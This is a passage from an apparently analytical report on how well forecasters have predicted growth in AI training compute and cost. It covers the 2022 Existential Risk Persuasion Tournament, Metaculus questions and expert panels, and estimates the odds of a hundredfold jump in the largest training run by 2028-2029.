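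However, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, and overestimated growth in compute and in the number of research papers. The difference between benchmark and compute questions was statistically significant.

The compute result comes from ten resolved questions, only two of which were about AI training runs. Six were about the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which Prieto notes are mainly for numerical simulation, and two were about the performance per dollar of graphics cards. The graphics-card forecasts had the largest errors. The median for January 2022 was three times the true value because a shortage after the start of the pandemic had driven prices up. The true value was below the median on eight of the ten questions, but several questions covered the same quantity at different dates, so these aren't eight independent errors.

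The tournament's forecasts were only slightly more accurate than chance. Their average logarithmic score was 0.70, against 2.17 for all resolved questions of this type on Metaculus. Forecasts on both questions about the largest training run scored 0.87, slightly better than the tournament's average. Prieto found no sign that scores got worse with longer horizons or better with more forecasters. But nearly all the questions he analyzed had between 25 and 100 forecasters, so this finding doesn't justify trusting a crowd of five.

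### The 2022 tournament and the cost of a run

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered forecasting questions about catastrophic risks. They worked in teams that exchanged written arguments. One question was how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

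Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that the superforecasters' median 2024 forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run was $35 million. Their typical 90% range was $10 million to $70 million, and the experts' median was $60 million. Each question of this kind was answered by 31 or 32 superforecasters. By 2023, Epoch AI already estimated the cost of the most expensive run at $60 million, so the superforecasters' median had proved too low more than a year before the deadline.

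The superforecasters' forecast may have been wrong before they submitted it. The question covered unreleased models, and OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 two months before the tournament closed. Cottier and colleagues put the cost of that run at $40 million, and other methods give higher estimates. Metaculus' question *What will the most expensive AI training run be* has resolved at $178 million for one year. That year must be 2024 or earlier if Epoch AI's estimate of $490 million for Grok 4, released in 2025, is even roughly right. Measured against the $178 million figure, the superforecasters were too low by a factor of five.

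Hadshar reports the teams' reasons for their forecasts. One team wrote that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years, with AlphaZero and PaLM in the same range. Another compared GPT-3's cost of $4.6 million with the $0.2–1.5 billion that OpenAI's old trend would have required by 2021. Teams also cited cost-cutting at Meta and Google.

The most specific argument drew on DeepMind's Chinchilla, which had outperformed a larger model by training on more text. One team concluded that text would run short, that developers would use less compute in the near term, and that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. GPT-4 used 36 times as much training compute as Chinchilla. Chinchilla's result had also favoured using extra compute to train on more data, which developers were able to find.

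The tournament's long-run forecasts imply very slow growth. Between 2024 and 2050, the superforecasters' medians have spending on the largest run doubling every 8.4 years and the price of computing halving every 4.1 years. Over three years, compute would then grow by

2^(3/8.4) × 2^(3/4.1) = 1.28 × 1.66 = 2.1

At the fastest growth within the forecasters' typical range, spending doubles every 6.7 years and the price of compute halves every 2.6, so training compute grows about 3.0-fold in three years. These rates are averages over 26 years, so forecasters could have expected faster growth at the start. Still, Grok 4 used 24 times as much compute as GPT-4 and came out only 28 months later. Its estimated cost was 14 times the median forecast for 2024.

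In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy made a forecast that came closer, though it erred on the high side. She projected a $1 billion training run by 2025, about twice Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. By 2022 she thought such a run less likely.

### Whether the errors follow a pattern

In these cases, forecasts were too high until early 2023 and too low afterwards. The change came with GPT-4 rather than in 2020, since Metaculus' medians for 2022 and 2023 were both still too high.

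| Forecast | Made in | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Avogadro's number by the end of 2018 | 2018 or earlier | Leaned too high |
| Avogadro's number by the end of 2019 | Early 2019 | Too high |
| No two-year interval without a doubling | 2019 | Too high |
| Record in January 2022 | 2021 | 1.3x too high |
| Record in February 2023 | 2021 | 1.8x too high |
| Cost of the largest run by the end of 2024 | 2022 | Too low, perhaps by 5x |
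| Most expensive run, Metaculus | Unclear | 1.4x too low |

The last row uses a median of $128 million, which Metaculus displays beside the result of $178 million. As with the compute group, the median and the result may be for different years.

The seven errors, a run of "high" followed by a run of "low", come from about three events. The first three forecasts all missed the plateau after AlphaGo Zero, the next two covered the slow recovery before GPT-4, and the last two missed the jump that came with GPT-4 and its successors. Three coin flips would produce this kind of pattern a quarter of the time, compared with about 5% of the time for seven, so the pattern is less convincing than it would be if the seven errors were independent.

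The evidence for a bias is also weaker in larger samples. Prieto looked at 34 resolved questions from late 2019 and early 2020, forecast by a mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts. These forecasts showed no bias towards fast or slow progress, and the numerical ones scored much better than those in the later tournament (1.77 against 0.70). He also cites a July 2021 analysis that found only weak and inconclusive evidence that Metaculus forecasts overestimated the speed of AI progress.

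The forecasters' written reasons are better evidence than whether their forecasts were too high or too low. In 2019, forecasters had just seen OpenAI's chart and a supposedly huge run for AlphaStar, and they started from growth of 10x a year. In 2022, they had seen four years of flat costs and added a modest multiplier. Both groups treated the last few years as normal just before the growth rate changed. If forecasters still do this, those writing after GPT-6 Astra, when the record has grown more slowly than the trend, may forecast too low for 2029. Those who last updated in 2025, soon after Grok 3 had multiplied the record, may have forecast too high, but judging by their numbers, they seem not to have expected such jumps to continue.

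Experts have recently underestimated benchmark results as well. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. This error is weak evidence that experts also underestimate compute, because Metaculus' tournament forecasters underestimated benchmark results but overestimated compute in the same period.

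### Open forecasts for 2027 to 2031

No open forecast directly addresses whether the record will grow a hundredfold in three years. The closest is the question for the last date in Metaculus' maximum-compute group, which Metaculus expects to resolve at the end of 2030. Forecasting closed in March 2025, and Metaculus counted 77 forecasters for the whole group, so fewer may have answered for this date. The table uses 3 × 10^23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero and 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4.

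| Record by the end of 2030 | Petaflop/s-days | FLOP | Times AlphaGo Zero | Times Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 7.0 million | 6.1 × 10^26 | 2,000 | 1.2 |
| Median | 72 million | 6.2 × 10^27 | 21,000 | 12 |
| Upper quartile | 1.1 billion | 9.5 × 10^28 | 320,000 | 190 |

A run 100 times the size of Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^28 FLOP, lies between the median and the upper quartile. If the distribution is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale between those points, the forecasters gave it about a 30% chance of happening by the end of 2030. They gave about a 25% chance to a run 100 times the size of GPT-6 Astra's, at 9 × 10^28 FLOP.

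These forecasts are out of date. They assign a probability of about 29% to a record below 9 × 10^26 FLOP, a level GPT-6 Astra has already reached if its reported total is right. Correcting for this by removing that 29% and rescaling the rest raises the two chances to 43% and 36%.

| Jump | End of the three years | Chance by the end of 2030, as forecast | After removing values already passed |
|---|---|---|---|
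| 100 times Grok 4 | July 2028 | 30% | 43% |
| 100 times GPT-6 Astra | September 2029 | 25% | 36% |

These are upper limits on the chances the forecast implies for each jump, because the three-year deadlines come before the end of 2030. The forecast doesn't show how much lower the three-year chances should be, but its median implies growth of only 1.6x a year from Grok 3, or about fourfold in three years. Growth of 4.64x a year from Grok 3 until the end of 2030 would lead to 3.4 × 10^30 FLOP. The forecast gives that about a 6% chance, on the rough assumption that its upper tail is also normal on a logarithmic scale.

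Metaculus' main current question, *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP) used* (2022), should be more useful. It covers the record by each of several years and had 98 forecasters in June 2026. Its headline figure, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, equals Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, so it probably describes the record of 2025 and not a future one. The forecasters' odds of a hundredfold jump from GPT-6 Astra are the share of the distribution for 2029 above 9 × 10^28 FLOP. For a jump from Grok 4, they are the share of the distribution for 2028 above 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Both year-end dates allow a few months more than three years.

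The median forecast on a Metaculus question can move a lot when few people forecast. Another Metaculus question, *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%*, asks for the largest training run before the world economy first grows by more than 30% in a year. In June 2026, the median of eight forecasters was 5.5 × 10^30 FLOP, which is 18 million times AlphaGo Zero's compute and 11,000 times Grok 4's. That was 15 times an earlier median of 3.7 × 10^29 from seven forecasters. The question has no fixed date, so its forecasts don't provide odds for the next three years.

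The question about stolen models had only two forecasters by June 2026. They gave a 77.5% chance that a model trained with more than "10e28" FLOP would be stolen before 2028. Read literally, "10e28" is 10^29, so someone would have to train a model with 200 times Grok 4's compute, and someone else would have to steal it, by the end of 2027. No data centre that Epoch AI expects by then could do the training in that time. If the forecasters meant 10^28, the model would need 20 times Grok 4's compute, and 77.5% would still be implausibly high.

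A crowd forecast can also include outdated predictions. In June 2026, 28 forecasters expected the largest model from non-authoritarian countries to exceed the largest from authoritarian ones by 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP on 1 January 2030. That is only 4% of GPT-6 Astra's reported compute. A gap that small would require the two sides to be almost level by 2030, so the forecast more likely reflects predictions made when 10^25 FLOP was still a very large run.

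Metaculus forecasts of training cost use a scale that ends at $1 billion. A run 100 times the size of Grok 4's would cost roughly $15–31 billion by 2028, so a forecaster who expected such a run could only enter "more than $1 billion". The question had 25 forecasters in October 2025. Its medians for successive later years, which are still open, are $379 million, $873 million and about $1 billion. The first is already below the estimated cost of Grok 4.

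The RAND Forecasting Initiative's threshold of 10^27 FLOP is 3,300 times the training compute of AlphaGo Zero but only twice that of Grok 4. Even a probability close to 100% would therefore be almost no evidence that a hundredfold jump is coming. A low probability would be evidence against one, because a crowd that doubted that training compute would double by mid-2027 could hardly expect it to grow a hundredfold by mid-2028.

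Expert panels have mostly forecast the conditions for large runs. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, economists and superforecasters, between 20 November and 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the world's largest class of data centres to reach 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. Superforecasters expected 86. A run 100 times the size of GPT-6 Astra's would need about 6.5 gigawatts if it lasted 8.6 months, or 7% of the capacity the median expert forecast. That capacity would be enough for the run, but most of it will serve other purposes, and the forecast doesn't cover how much any one developer could use.

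An earlier pilot survey by the same institute asked whether AI could speed up its own development. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that the median expert put the chance of a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute by 2029 at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 8%. Effective compute includes improvements in algorithms as well as physical compute, so it can rise quickly while training runs stay the same size. Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical compute unlikely. Their view is consistent with a hundredfold jump within three years, because Epoch AI's figure of 5x a year for current growth would produce one without any acceleration.
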